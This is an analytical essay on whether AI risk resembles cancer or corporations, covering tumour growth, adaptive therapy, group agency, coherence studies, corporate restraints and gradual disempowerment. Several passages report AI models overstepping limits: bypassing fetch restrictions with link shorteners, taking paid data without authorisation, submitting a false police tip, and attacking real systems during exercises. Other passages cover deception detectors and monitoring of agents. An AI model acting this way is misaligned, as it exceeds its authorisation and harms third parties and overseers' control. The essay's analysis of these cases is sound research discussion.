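The table makes the two kinds of growth look easier to tell apart than they are. Steady growth of 50% a month would also take the tumour to about 125 after a year, so a doctor who measured it only at the beginning and end of that year couldn't tell which curve it was following. *New Concepts in Breast Cancer Emerge from Analyzing Clinical Data* criticises Laird for comparing the Gompertz curve with an exponential that matched only its starting rate, as the table does, and doubts that breast tumours follow the curve at all. Doctors also tend to treat tumours soon after finding them, and according to *Analysis of inter-patient variations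 in tumour growth rate*, an exponential usually describes the short stretch of growth they see.

A tumour whose growth slows can still kill its host if its ceiling is above the lethal size. If this one became lethal at a size of 600, it would kill after about 26 months, rather than the nine it would take if growth stayed exponential. The same applies to forecasts about AI. Leahy accepts that self-improving AI systems will level off at some point, but expects this to happen very far from where they are now. To answer him, a critic would have to show that they will level off before they become dangerous, not just that no exponential lasts for ever.

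### No plan, and usually no next patient

A tumour can't plan its way round a treatment, as an AI might, so the comparison understates how dangerous AI could be. Cancer also usually dies with its host. Capp and colleagues note that transmissible cancers are the exception, such as the facial tumours that Tasmanian devils pass on by biting each other. Other cancers have to evolve their adaptations afresh in each patient. A company that ruins one town can move to the next, and a developer can copy everything a model has learned to a thousand new customers overnight, which makes both more like infections than tumours. But an AI that understood its dependence on people would have a reason to keep them alive, which no tumour has. When Hagens suggested that a superintelligence would need humans to supply its energy, Leahy replied that it would, "for a while".

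The most difficult problem for the comparison is that cancer is a departure from health. Doctors know what a healthy liver looks like because they have seen many. Nobody has seen a healthy superintelligence, and people who agree on all the facts about Phoenix can still disagree about how big it should be. In some cases, a developer's intentions can serve as the standard instead. Within days, OpenAI withdrew the update that made ChatGPT so agreeable, which shows that something had gone wrong by the company's own standards. But Leahy's main complaint is about products that hold people's attention exactly as their makers intended. Anyone who calls those products a cancer must already have decided what a healthy society looks like, and biology doesn't help with that decision.

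### What the metaphor invites

The critic Susan Sontag objected to cancer metaphors in *Illness as Metaphor* (1978), which she wrote after treatment for breast cancer. She argued that calling something a cancer encourages fatalism and justifies severe measures, because people think of cancer as deadly and of its treatment as a war. Nazi speakers in the 1930s had compared Jews to a cancer and added that a surgeon must cut out healthy tissue as well. Sontag admitted that she had once called the white race the cancer of human history. She also thought the metaphor was unfair to patients, who had to hear their illness used as a name for evil.

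It matters whether the comparison casts economic growth or humanity as the cancer. O'Toole treats the saying that likens economic growth to cancer separately from a related one that likens humanity to cancer. The physician Alan Gregg proposed the latter in *Science* in 1955 as a speculation, conceding that it had no experimental proof or record of successful prediction. People can easily move from the first comparison to the second because cities grow by adding people. EconoSpeak discusses Abbey's essays alongside the manifesto of the gunman who attacked El Paso in 2019, which presents extermination as a way to preserve the status quo when companies, governments and ordinary Americans refuse to change. Abbey argued against growth throughout his career and committed no such attack, but the belief that a growing population is a disease gives readers no reason to limit their response to planning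 laws.

The metaphor is less dangerous when Leahy uses it, because his targets are companies and software. When Hagens asked whether "algorithmic chemotherapy" existed, Leahy said yes, and described making companies pay for the harm they cause, even if that destroyed the business models of some of the largest. He also wants governments to ban building superintelligence, and insists on lawful, non-violent means. A ban would still be a severe measure, and his case for it depends on his estimate that, if nobody does anything, there is a 50% to 80% chance of humanity being extinct or nearly so within fifty years. That estimate needs separate evidence, because the comparison with cancer doesn't support it.

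### Containing a tumour

Trying to destroy every cell is not the best treatment for some cancers, though Sontag's worry assumes that this is the natural response to the disease. Doctors usually give patients with advanced prostate cancer as much of a drug as they can tolerate until it stops working. This kills the cells that are sensitive to the drug and leaves the resistant ones with no competitors.

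Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution-based mathematical models significantly prolong response to abiraterone*, tried to keep some of the sensitive cells alive. Resistance is a disadvantage when the drug is absent, so sensitive cells should then outcompete resistant ones. Seventeen men took abiraterone until their level of PSA, a blood protein that roughly tracks the size of the cancer, had fallen by more than half. They then stopped taking it until their PSA returned to its original level. The researchers compared them with 16 men who had responded equally well at first but chose to take the drug continuously.

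| | Adaptive treatment | Continuous treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 17 | 16 |
| Median time until the cancer progressed | 33.5 months | 14.3 months |
| Median survival | 58.5 months | 31.3 months |

The men on adaptive treatment were, on average, off the drug 46% of the time. Four were still stable after more than four years.

Zhang and colleagues explain the result with a model of competition between the two types of cell. If there is room for 10,000 cells, the number of resistant cells, *R*, grows in proportion to

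1 − (*R* + *αS*)/10,000,

where *S* is the number of sensitive cells and *α* measures how strongly each of them holds back the resistant ones. When *R* is small, resistant cells start to die out once *S* exceeds 10,000/*α*. The researchers had assumed before the trial that *α* was about 2, which would require 5,000 sensitive cells. The trial data suggested about 6, so 1,667 would be enough. In their simulations, stopping the drug after PSA had fallen by only 20% worked better than waiting for it to fall by 80%, because the longer course killed too many of the useful competitors.

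The trial was small and not randomised, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. The death rate was 59% lower with adaptive treatment, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 17% to 80%. Zhang and colleagues call for larger trials. Taking breaks alone doesn't seem to be enough, since *Systems biology successes and areas for opportunity in prostate cancer* reports that earlier trials with fixed schedules found little or no benefit. Zhang and colleagues blame the long first course of treatment in some of those trials, which they think had nearly wiped out the sensitive cells before the breaks began.

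Sometimes people should get rid of a harmful AI instead of containing it. Doctors still try to cure cancers they catch early, and use adaptive treatment for patients they can't cure. Similarly, a developer who finds a dangerous fault in a model that runs only on the company's own computers can switch the model off. Containment becomes relevant once copies are out of reach, as with scam programs that criminals run all over the world. Even then, it requires a reliable measure of growth, like PSA, and an opponent that can't work out the schedule and wait.

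The trial's more useful lesson is that an incomplete treatment selects for whatever it fails to kill. If developers train a model until a detector no longer finds any deception, they may have removed all the deception or only the kinds that the detector can find. In *Towards Integrated Alignment*, Reis and La Cava (2025) draw a similar conclusion from the immune system, which uses many types of cell to recognise many types of threat. They accept that the analogy has limits, but recommend using one kind of method to correct a model and another to check it. For instance, a developer might train a model on its answers and then look for deception in its internal workings.

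## Who intends the harm, and who is to blame

A doctor can control a prostate tumour by stopping and restarting a drug, because the tumour can't predict what the doctor will do next. Anyone who wants to manage an AI system in a similar way needs to know whether the system can predict what they will do. Comparisons with companies, markets and tumours obscure this question because they mix up agents that plan, processes that select and diseases that spread.

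A planner may stop if somebody changes its reasons for acting, for example by threatening a fine. A selection process has no reasons, so people have to change which variants survive. A disease can spread without a plan and without any change in the germ, as long as each patient infects more than one other person on average. If each patient would infect three, the epidemic shrinks once precautions prevent more than two-thirds of those infections. Faulty code that programmers copy from one another spreads in much the same way, and the remedy is to stop the copying.

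### Blocking the usual route

In 1890 the psychologist William James suggested a way to recognise a planner. Iron filings move towards a magnet much as Romeo moves towards Juliet. But if a card covers the magnet, the filings stay pressed against the card, whereas Romeo climbs over a wall, changing his path to reach the same end. This suggests testing whether any growth-maximising system, when something blocks its usual route, finds a new one because of where the new one leads.

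A tumour can seem to act with intent when it keeps growing despite treatment. Some lung cancers depend on a growth receptor called EGFR, and when a drug blocks it, a few of them start growing with the help of another receptor, MET. This requires no intent, because some cells happen to have extra copies of the MET gene and keep dividing while the others die.

Whether a harmful process can plan affects how to fight it. Suppose that a tumour has a billion cells and that one in ten million can survive a certain drug. About 100 cells will survive, and the tumour will grow back. Suppose doctors also give a second drug that works differently, which one cell in ten million can survive. If the two kinds of resistance are independent, one cell in 100 trillion can survive both drugs, so the chance that this tumour contains such a cell is about 1 in 100,000. A second obstacle is therefore very effective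 against a process that gets through by luck, but it may help much less against a planner, which can study both obstacles before it acts.

In March 2021 a container ship, the *Ever Given*, blocked the Suez Canal for six days. Some shipping companies sent their vessels round the Cape of Good Hope because that route also led to Europe. Those companies pass the test, but the market as a whole doesn't, because nobody was trying to keep up the volume of world trade. If every company had found the detour too expensive, trade would have fallen.

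Volkswagen's engineers realised in 2006 that a new diesel engine could not meet American limits on nitrogen oxides and still appeal to buyers. They wrote software that recognised an official emissions test and ran the pollution controls properly only during the test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. People chose this new method because it served an existing goal, selling diesels in America. It is less obvious whether the company chose it or only some of its employees did.

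Current AI agents also find detours. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude used link-shortening services to get round limits in its tool for fetching web pages, and others in which it reached data behind a token or a fee. In one of these, according to Kanchwala's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation*, Claude requested a token to query a dashboard of vote counts from the state of Georgia. The data is normally for sale, and no human had authorised the request. Claude did not access voter registration records. Anthropic classes most of the behaviour in its report as "persistence", which it describes in terms close to a definition of passing the test: Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping", as quoted in Fortune's *After Anthropic's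 Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

The false tip in Fortune's headline is a different sort of failure. Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a Philadelphia police page, it filled in a form indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The model had met no obstacle and was following its instructions, but on this page it should have done nothing.

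Even the detours are not conclusive, because a model may have learned in training that trying another tool often helps, and do so out of something like habit. An experimenter could check by offering two clearly labelled detours, only one of which reaches the data, and then swapping both the labels and the destinations. A model that plans would switch to the detour that now reaches the data instead of repeating its earlier choice out of habit.

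A system can pass this test without having desires or a conscience. A navigation app finds a new route when the police close a road, but nobody blames the app if traffic on the new route disturbs residents, because blame requires more than the ability to plan.

### When a company counts as an agent

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit set out three conditions for agency, none of which mentions consciousness. An agent has states that represent how things are, states that specify how things should be, and the capacity to act when the two don't match. A small robot that finds cylinders lying on their sides and stands them upright would qualify.

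An organisation that meets the conditions for agency is a *group agent*. Its members' separate aims do not fully explain its goals and beliefs. List and Pettit's argument for taking such agents seriously rests on a problem with voting. Suppose three directors will release a product only if it is both safe and profitable.

| | Is it safe? | Is it profitable? | Release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
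| Second director | Yes | No | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each of the three directors is consistent, but a majority believes the product is safe, a majority believes it is profitable, and a majority votes against releasing it. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that no procedure can rule out such contradictions if it accepts any consistent set of opinions, counts everyone equally and settles every question in the same way. A board that wants to be consistent must therefore sometimes overrule a majority of its members. For instance, it could vote only on safety and profit, and then release the product even though two of the three directors oppose it.

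If the product then injures somebody, every director has an excuse. The first relied on colleagues to catch mistakes, the second voted for safety but against the release, and the third was right all along. List and Pettit think that blaming only individuals can leave too little blame for the harm done. They also think a group can itself be responsible, provided that it faces a morally important choice, can understand what is at stake, and controls which option it takes.

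Pettit's example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that left Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The official inquiry criticised members of the crew, but also found that the company was, from top to bottom, "infected with the disease of sloppiness". The metaphor is odd in a finding of fault, because nobody blames a patient for catching a disease, but the facts supported the finding. Captains had asked for bridge lights to show whether the doors were shut, and managers had dismissed the idea. The company therefore had the information and the power to prevent the accident.

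DuPont met the same conditions in 1984, since its medical department had explained the danger of PFOA and its executives could have stopped using the chemical. This does not excuse the individuals, because List and Pettit hold that a group's responsibility is additional to that of its members. American courts likewise held both Volkswagen and individual employees responsible. The company pleaded guilty to crimes in 2017, and two of its employees went to prison.

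List extended the argument to AI in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), noting that companies and AI systems are both non-human agents that can affect society. An AI that represents its surroundings and acts on goals is an agent by the 2011 definition. To bear responsibility, it would also have to reason about right and wrong and act on its conclusions. List thinks future systems might do this and could then have a limited form of legal personhood. He wants regulators to allow autonomous systems in high-stakes work only if designers have built them to be moral agents, somebody has accepted liability, or both.

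Liability is much easier to check than whether an AI will act ethically. A regulator can read an insurance contract, but an AI that reasons well about ethics in a test may not act on that reasoning at work.

### The category-error objection

In an article in *Science* in March 2025, Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued that large AI models are cultural and social technologies, comparable to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. They think this whole approach rests on a category error, because it treats the models as self-motivated agents in the making.

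Farrell and Shalizi develop the idea in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call a language model a "coarse-graining", by which they mean a condensed summary of the kind that prices and official categories also provide. A person who asks a chatbot for advice is dealing indirectly with all the people who wrote the text it learned from, although it feels like talking to a machine. Farrell and Shalizi see no real intention in markets or bureaucracies, yet people have long treated both as intelligent beings with benign or hostile aims. They argue that current talk about AI borrows from this habit.

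This account explains some harms better than any explanation based on goals. Farrell and Shalizi note that training a model for good average performance means accepting worse results in rare situations to get better results in common ones. Suppose that 1% of the people who use an AI benefits adviser have unusual circumstances. Version A gives correct advice to 98% of ordinary users and 60% of unusual ones, while version B gives correct advice to 96% of each group. A has the higher average, at 97.6%, so training for the average alone would select A. Unusual users would then get bad advice ten times as often as they would from B. No part of the system was aimed at this result, and asking what the model was trying to do to these users would not help anyone find the cause.

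The objection is weaker when a model acts. A model that only writes one answer is quite like a library. But if software lets it choose an action, see the result and choose again until it finishes a task, it can respond to obstacles, as Claude did with the link shorteners. The comparison with bureaucracies also supports the objection less than it might seem to, because List and Pettit would count a well-organised government department as an agent. Part of the disagreement is over how much the word "agent" should imply.

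"Self-motivated" implies much more than List and Pettit's definition. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed several incidents in which its models had attacked real computer systems during security exercises. The models kept trying to solve their assigned exercises, though they sometimes tried to abandon the task, and they did not conceal what they had done. They were pursuing goals that people had set. When researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the target was not a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm was more likely and attacked anyway. An employee who did that would deserve blame even though the goal was the employer's.

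There is some evidence that models can act on motives nobody assigned them. Case studies on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describe models that acted against a user's instructions in order to protect another model, influence an evaluation or steer a human colleague. Researchers designed these scenarios to look for such behaviour, so the results are better evidence that it can happen than of how often it does. "Category error" is too strong a term for attributing motives to agents that work through a task in many steps. But a model's persistence at a task does not show that it has plans for after the task is done.

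### Whether cleverer systems are more single-minded

An AI model's persistence can vary from run to run, whereas Bostrom's machine would make paperclips every time. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and left the model's internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

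Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, an AI researcher, has argued that we should expect this sort of inconsistency from clever systems. The paperclip story assumes that a superintelligence would be *supercoherent*, pursuing one goal far more consistently than any person or institution does. People are the cleverest animals, yet they often undermine their own plans. To see whether intelligence and coherence go together, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) recruited 14 scientists with backgrounds in neuroscience or machine learning.

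Four people listed 60 AI models, non-human organisms, well-known humans and human institutions. Five judges ranked every entry by intelligence, and another six ranked them by coherence, which the instructions described partly as how well a single fixed goal explains an entity's behaviour. The judges didn't know the hypothesis. Among living creatures, organisations and AI models alike, the entries judged more intelligent were also judged less coherent.

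Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot study, and it supports only a modest conclusion. The judges agreed fairly well about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, so they may not have been ranking the same thing. We may also see less purpose in clever creatures because we understand them less. A crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone but do many more things that puzzle us. At least one judge put every organisation above every individual human in intelligence because organisations consist of humans.

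The comparison with companies also reveals a gap in the reassuring conclusion. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique of later work on the same theory, suggests that Google is less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees. It is also much more powerful. An early reply to *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, the forum version of Sohl-Dickstein's post, similarly objects that a strong agent doesn't have to be coherent to harm a weaker one; people have driven species to extinction without agreeing on any goal.

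Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions with measurements. Sohl-Dickstein was one of the researchers. They gave models the same task many times and split the error into two parts,

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ from one another. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance.

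| Answers over many attempts | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3 | 9 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 and 4, equally often | 9 | 1 | 10% |
| −3 and 3, equally often | 0 | 9 | 100% |

A model that consistently pursued the wrong goal would resemble the first row, while one whose mistakes were more like industrial accidents would resemble the last.

The researchers tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. To check whether this was just because hard questions take longer, they also compared short and long attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate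 as the short ones but noticeably more incoherent.

As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors on easy questions became more coherent. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models, with up to about 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Larger versions did better overall, but they reduced bias faster than variance, meaning they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently. Averaging several attempts reduced variance, as theory predicts, but an agent can't do this with actions it can't undo, such as sending an email.

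The critique objects that the measure has little to do with coherence as most people understand it. A model that made almost no mistakes could still score near 100% if those few were random, while a broken model that always gave the same wrong answer would score 0%. The critique also argues that coherence stayed the same or improved with model size in most of the experiments. In the replies to *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, members of the research team concede that the word "coherence" caused confusion and that they overstated some claims about superintelligence. They stand by the result on task length, and argue that a model secretly working towards its own ends would show up in their measure as bias.

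That last claim holds only if the model works towards those ends nearly every time. To apply the measure to the security test, we can treat the 43 runs as attempts at one task and score each run 1 if Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and 0 if it didn't. It did so in nine runs, so the average is 0.21, the squared bias is 0.04 and the variance is 0.17, which gives an error-incoherence of 79%. The model could have chosen each step within any one of those nine runs because it led to the data, even though the overall result looks like a series of accidents. For the blocked-route test, it matters whether a model's errors are consistent within a single attempt, which the replies acknowledge the paper didn't study.

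The tasks also had correct answers that matched what people wanted. Hägele and colleagues warn that if developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias could dominate as models improve. Their work is a reason to doubt that every capable AI will turn into a paperclip maximiser by accident, but it is not reassuring about a model that somebody has trained to maximise the wrong quantity.

### What the choice of words changes

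Whether people call an AI an agent, a tool or a disease may affect what they want done about it. The best-known evidence that metaphors can have this effect comes from Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky (2011), who had people read a short report on rising crime in a fictional city and suggest a solution. When the report called crime a beast, 71% of readers wanted stronger law enforcement, compared with 54% when it called crime a virus. Readers of the virus version were more likely to suggest social reforms. Only about 3% of participants thought the metaphor had influenced them.

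Gerard Steen and colleagues (2014) repeated the study in four experiments, adding a version of the report without the metaphor and, in two of the experiments, asking people's opinions before they read it. They found no effect of the metaphor. Reading about crime made people keener on enforcement whichever version they read. Thibodeau and Boroditsky responded in 2015 with new experiments in which the metaphor again had an effect. One word may shift opinion, but evidently not reliably, so it would be rash to assume that calling AI a cancer makes the public want to get rid of it.

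In 2018 the auction house Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait made with AI, for $432,500, and much of the publicity treated the software as the artist. Ziv Epstein and colleagues (2020) studied how people assign credit and blame for such works. They found that people who saw an AI as more humanlike gave it more responsibility. They also described the AI to some participants as a tool and to others as an agent. Those who read the agent description gave less responsibility to the artist who had used the system and more to the technologist who had developed it.

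In this experiment, calling the AI an agent led people to hold its user less responsible, whereas the common worry is that such language excuses the AI's makers. The experiment concerned a portrait, and the finding may not apply to an injury. But it suggests that if a company's AI agent lies to a supplier, humanlike language might reduce the blame on the company that deployed it more than on the developer that trained it.

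The public is moving towards such language on its own. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) collected more than 12,000 metaphors for AI from a representative sample of Americans over 12 months and grouped them into 20 main types, ranging from tools to thieves. Over that time, the metaphors became 34% more humanlike and 41% warmer. How people pictured AI predicted only about a fifth of the differences in how much they trusted it. The study can't show whether the metaphors or the trust came first, because people who already trusted a chatbot might have started to describe it as a friend.

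Lawmakers and courts choose metaphors too, often without noticing. In a review for the Institute for Law & AI, Matthijs Maas sorts 55 AI metaphors by whether they describe what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for or what effects it has. Metaphors from different groups can all be apt and still suggest different laws. For example, calling AI a brain directs a regulator's attention to what happens inside the machine, while calling it a pollutant directs attention to limiting what comes out. Maas recommends that policymakers examine what an analogy leaves out and try several before settling on a rule.

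Fortune's headline about the false tip in Philadelphia names Anthropic as Claude's maker but describes the software as submitting the tip. In a statement that Fortune quotes, the police department said "technology companies" must prevent their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

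## Why corporations can be restrained, and whether AI could be

The Philadelphia police could direct their demand at technology companies because a company has an office, a bank account and managers who want to avoid court. People who expect society to cope with AI often point out that it has coped with corporations. How reassuring that is depends on what restrains corporations. The people who run them think no better or faster than the people trying to stop them. Companies also need staff and customers, who can leave, and governments can use the law to fine or dissolve a company.

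### Many minds of ordinary quality

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished three ways a mind could far surpass ours. A speed superintelligence thinks like a person but much faster, a collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds working together, and a quality superintelligence has better thoughts than any person could. AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk, places corporations closest to the collective kind, though Bostrom reserved that term for something much more powerful than any existing group. A company can design every part of a smartphone because its engineers can divide up the work. But the website suggests that ten thousand average physicists working together would probably have failed to come up with Einstein's theory of general relativity.

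Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about AI risk, similarly distinguishes tasks where a company can outperform its best member from tasks where it can't in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But if a company the size of Microsoft had wanted to win at Go in 2010, it could have done little more than find its strongest player. In 1999 Garry Kasparov played chess against thousands of people who voted on their moves over the internet, and won.

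Robert Miles built a simple model of how far adding people can make up for this. Everyone in a group suggests a strategy, and the group keeps the best one. Each person's suggestions have normally distributed scores with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, so about two-thirds fall between 80 and 120. The middle column of the table gives the expected score of the best suggestion.

| People | Best idea | Idea that an unreliable judge picks |
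|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 111 | 108 |
| 10 | 131 | 122 |
| 100 | 150 | 135 |
| 1,000 | 165 | 146 |
| 8 billion | 228 | 191 |

In his talk, Miles gives lower figures, 107 for two people and around 135 for a thousand, which would fit a standard deviation of about 11 rather than 20. His conclusion still holds, because a tenfold increase from 100 people to 1,000 adds only 15 points.

Miles also warns that the model overstates how well companies do, because in practice somebody has to judge which idea is best. The last column assumes that this judge's scores contain random errors as large as the differences in quality between people's ideas. A thousand people with this judge do slightly worse than a hundred with a perfect one. The figures are the same if the judge is perfect but half the variance in quality is common to everyone, perhaps because they all had the same training.

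On this scale, an AI whose average idea scored 230 would routinely match the best idea all of humanity could produce. The model explains why hiring more people won't produce the equivalent of such an AI, but it doesn't show whether anyone could build one.

### Ideas that nobody would have approved

In 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo made a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that a commentator took for a mistake, but that turned out to be a large part of why AlphaGo won the game. Miles argues that a company would never have played it, because even if an employee had suggested it, the people in charge would have turned it down. A company can therefore only be as clever as its managers are at recognising a good idea. This limit also protects outsiders, because if DuPont's executives could understand a plan for getting round a regulator, a regulator who found out about it probably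 could too.

This limit has loosened since Miles gave his talk, at least in mathematics. Proof checkers, programs that verify every logical step of a proof, now let people accept AI results they could not have judged unaided. Somebody still has to check that the formal statement expresses the intended claim, but that is usually much easier than following the proof.

No such checker exists for a business strategy or a change to an electricity grid's safety thresholds. People who want an AI's best ideas in these areas must sometimes approve plans they don't understand. A cautious manager can refuse, but may find it hard to keep refusing if competitors approve such plans and do well.

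### Throughput and latency

Miles distinguishes two kinds of speed. *Throughput* is how much work gets done in a given time, and *latency* is how long a single piece of work takes from start to finish. Mailing a disk full of data may achieve higher throughput than a dial-up connection, but the first byte takes days to arrive. Companies can likewise have high throughput without low latency. A thousand employees can quickly add up a very long list of numbers by each taking a part, but they can't speed up a simulation in which every step needs the result of the one before.

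Most work is a mixture. If a share *s* of a task has to happen in sequence, *n* people can finish it at most

1/(*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*)

times as fast as one person. When *s* is 10%, ten people are 5.3 times as fast and a thousand are 9.9 times as fast, and no number of people can make it ten. This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to work out how much extra processors will help. It leaves out the time that people spend in meetings. A machine that performed every step 100 times as fast would finish the whole task 100 times sooner.

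Miles thinks corporations are controllable in large part because they are slow, so even governments can sometimes react in time. They don't always manage to. DuPont used PFOA in West Virginia for more than sixty years, and it paid the largest settlement after it had stopped. Software could do as much as a company while reacting far faster than any person, and then a response that took years might come after all the damage was done. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree.

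But people restraining AI can use fast software too. Banks already have programs that block suspicious card payments within a second, without waiting for an employee. A similar program could check an AI agent's actions before they took effect. Safety would then depend less on how quickly people react and more on whether the program can recognise a harmful action, including one the agent has disguised.

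### People who can refuse

Yudkowsky points out that even a tobacco company consists entirely of people, who might object to a plan that turned them into paperclips. Employees' interests also differ from the company's in less extreme cases. An employee who arranged the murder of a rival firm's chief executive would risk prison, while the company would get most of the benefit. Courts can threaten managers with personal punishment, even if the crime would increase profits.

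This restraint is stronger when the harm would fall on the staff themselves. DuPont's medical department objected to the pollution but was overruled. Employees in that position can still resign or go to the press, and a company that needs their skills has to take that into account.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei describes using this dependence deliberately. He says he asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. Amodei has an interest in presenting Anthropic as a good influence, but the mechanism is plausible as long as skilled researchers are scarce. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support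 international work on ways to slow automated AI research. If companies could do that research without these employees, a threat to leave would put much less pressure on them.

Companies also have to deal with governments, customers and other companies of the same size, all made up of people who think at the same speed. Yudkowsky suggests that a paperclip maximiser might escape these constraints by improving its own algorithms, running on more hardware instead of hiring, and making copies of itself that cooperate perfectly. If it got far enough ahead of everyone else, it would not need to trade with them.

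Current AI systems are nowhere near this independent. They run in data centres that people own and pay for, which makes them more dependent on people than any company is. Their copies don't cooperate perfectly either: the teams of identical agents wasted a shared computing budget. Yudkowsky's list describes what would have to change before these restraints failed, so it is more useful as warning signs than as a description of AI today.

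### How long companies last

The law sets no expiry date for most companies, and people who compare them with superintelligences sometimes call them immortal. In *The mortality of companies*, Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015) examined more than 25,000 companies on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. They counted a company as born when it first reported sales and as dead when it stopped. The typical half-life was about ten years, and an old company was roughly as likely to disappear in the next year as a young one.

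Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45.1% of the corporate deaths in the study, and a company that is bought may carry on doing the same things under another name. Bankruptcy and liquidation together accounted for only 8%. The listed causes don't include a court dissolving a company as a punishment, although 28% of the deaths fall under "other". The study therefore refutes the idea that companies typically live for ever, but it is not evidence that the law ends them.

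Very old companies are harder to assess. Daepp and colleagues calculate that, with a death rate of 0.1 a year, about one company in 22,000 would survive for a century, and probably none of 100 million would survive for two. These estimates are too pessimistic, because their own half-life of ten years implies a death rate of about 0.07. At that rate, one company in 1,024 would last a century, and nearly a hundred of the 100 million would last two. *On the Mortality of Companies*, a later study, extrapolates to a maximum lifetime of 283 years if there were no mergers or takeovers. The Japanese builder Kongo Gumi lasted five times as long, from 578 until its liquidation in 2006.

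An AI model could be harder to get rid of than a company because it can exist in many places at once. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and 1,000 people keep a copy, dissolving the developer would not affect those copies. If each copy independently has a 50% chance of being lost every ten years, there is a 62% chance that at least one will still exist after a century, even if nobody makes another. But while the weights exist only on the developer's own computers, deleting a model is far easier than winding up a company, which has creditors, pensioners and contracts.

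### When institutions stop needing people

A company that needs its workers has to treat them well enough that they stay. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply this reasoning to whole societies, arguing that institutions have served people partly because they needed them, and that AI could remove the need. They call the result *gradual disempowerment*, which doesn't require any AI to seek power.

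Employers would replace workers with AI that was cheaper and better, and people would lose their wages and their ability to strike. A government that could tax automated companies and defend itself with automated weapons would depend less on its citizens' taxes and military service, so it would have less reason to please them. A cultural movement that persuaded its followers to stop working or having children used to die out, but AI could keep producing its films and sermons without any followers. Each change would make the others harder to resist, since people with less money have less influence over politicians.

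The idea is older than current AI systems. In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), Scott Alexander discussed automating corporations themselves as well as their workers. He compared the result to a strategy game in which players endlessly mine resources to build weapons, then use the weapons to conquer territory where they can mine more. He admitted he had probably gone too far.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that people would still own the machines. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If the systems do earn wages, governments can tax them. On this view, a few people would probably end up with most of the power, unless the AI is misaligned and works against its owners. The essay's guess is that everyone losing power to well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either of those outcomes.

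A hypothetical economy shows how much depends on the tax. Suppose wages make up 60% of a country's income and everyone earns the same wage, while the richest tenth of the population own 70% of the capital. The other nine-tenths then receive 66% of the income.

| | Share of income going to the other nine-tenths |
|---|---|
| People work for wages | 66% |
| AI does all the work, no tax | 30% |
| AI does all the work, half of all income taxed and shared equally | 60% |

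If the economy also tripled in size, most people would be richer than before even without the tax, so the objection refutes the claim that people must become poor. But people would benefit from the tax only as long as the government kept collecting it and sharing the proceeds, and by then most citizens could no longer pressure the government by stopping work. Their votes would still count if the people in power respected elections. It may make little difference to someone who owns no capital whether rich humans or machines ignore them.

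Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a different objection, that such scenarios leave out resistance. They include only feedback that makes the problem worse, so society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. People who lose their jobs might instead organise, vote for bans or sabotage data centres, and they might do so early because they expect worse. This is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would proceed smoothly. Timing also matters, because a strike is much more effective while employers still need the strikers.

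### Companies run by AI

Some lawyers want to give AI agents a corporate form so that the restraints that work on companies would apply to them too. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that no AI is yet a legal person. Companies are legal persons, but the law can ultimately reach the people behind them, whereas nobody can jail an AI. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) cites the legal scholar Shawn Bayern's argument that an autonomous system could already, in theory, have a limited liability company, because American law doesn't explicitly require a human to be involved in forming one.

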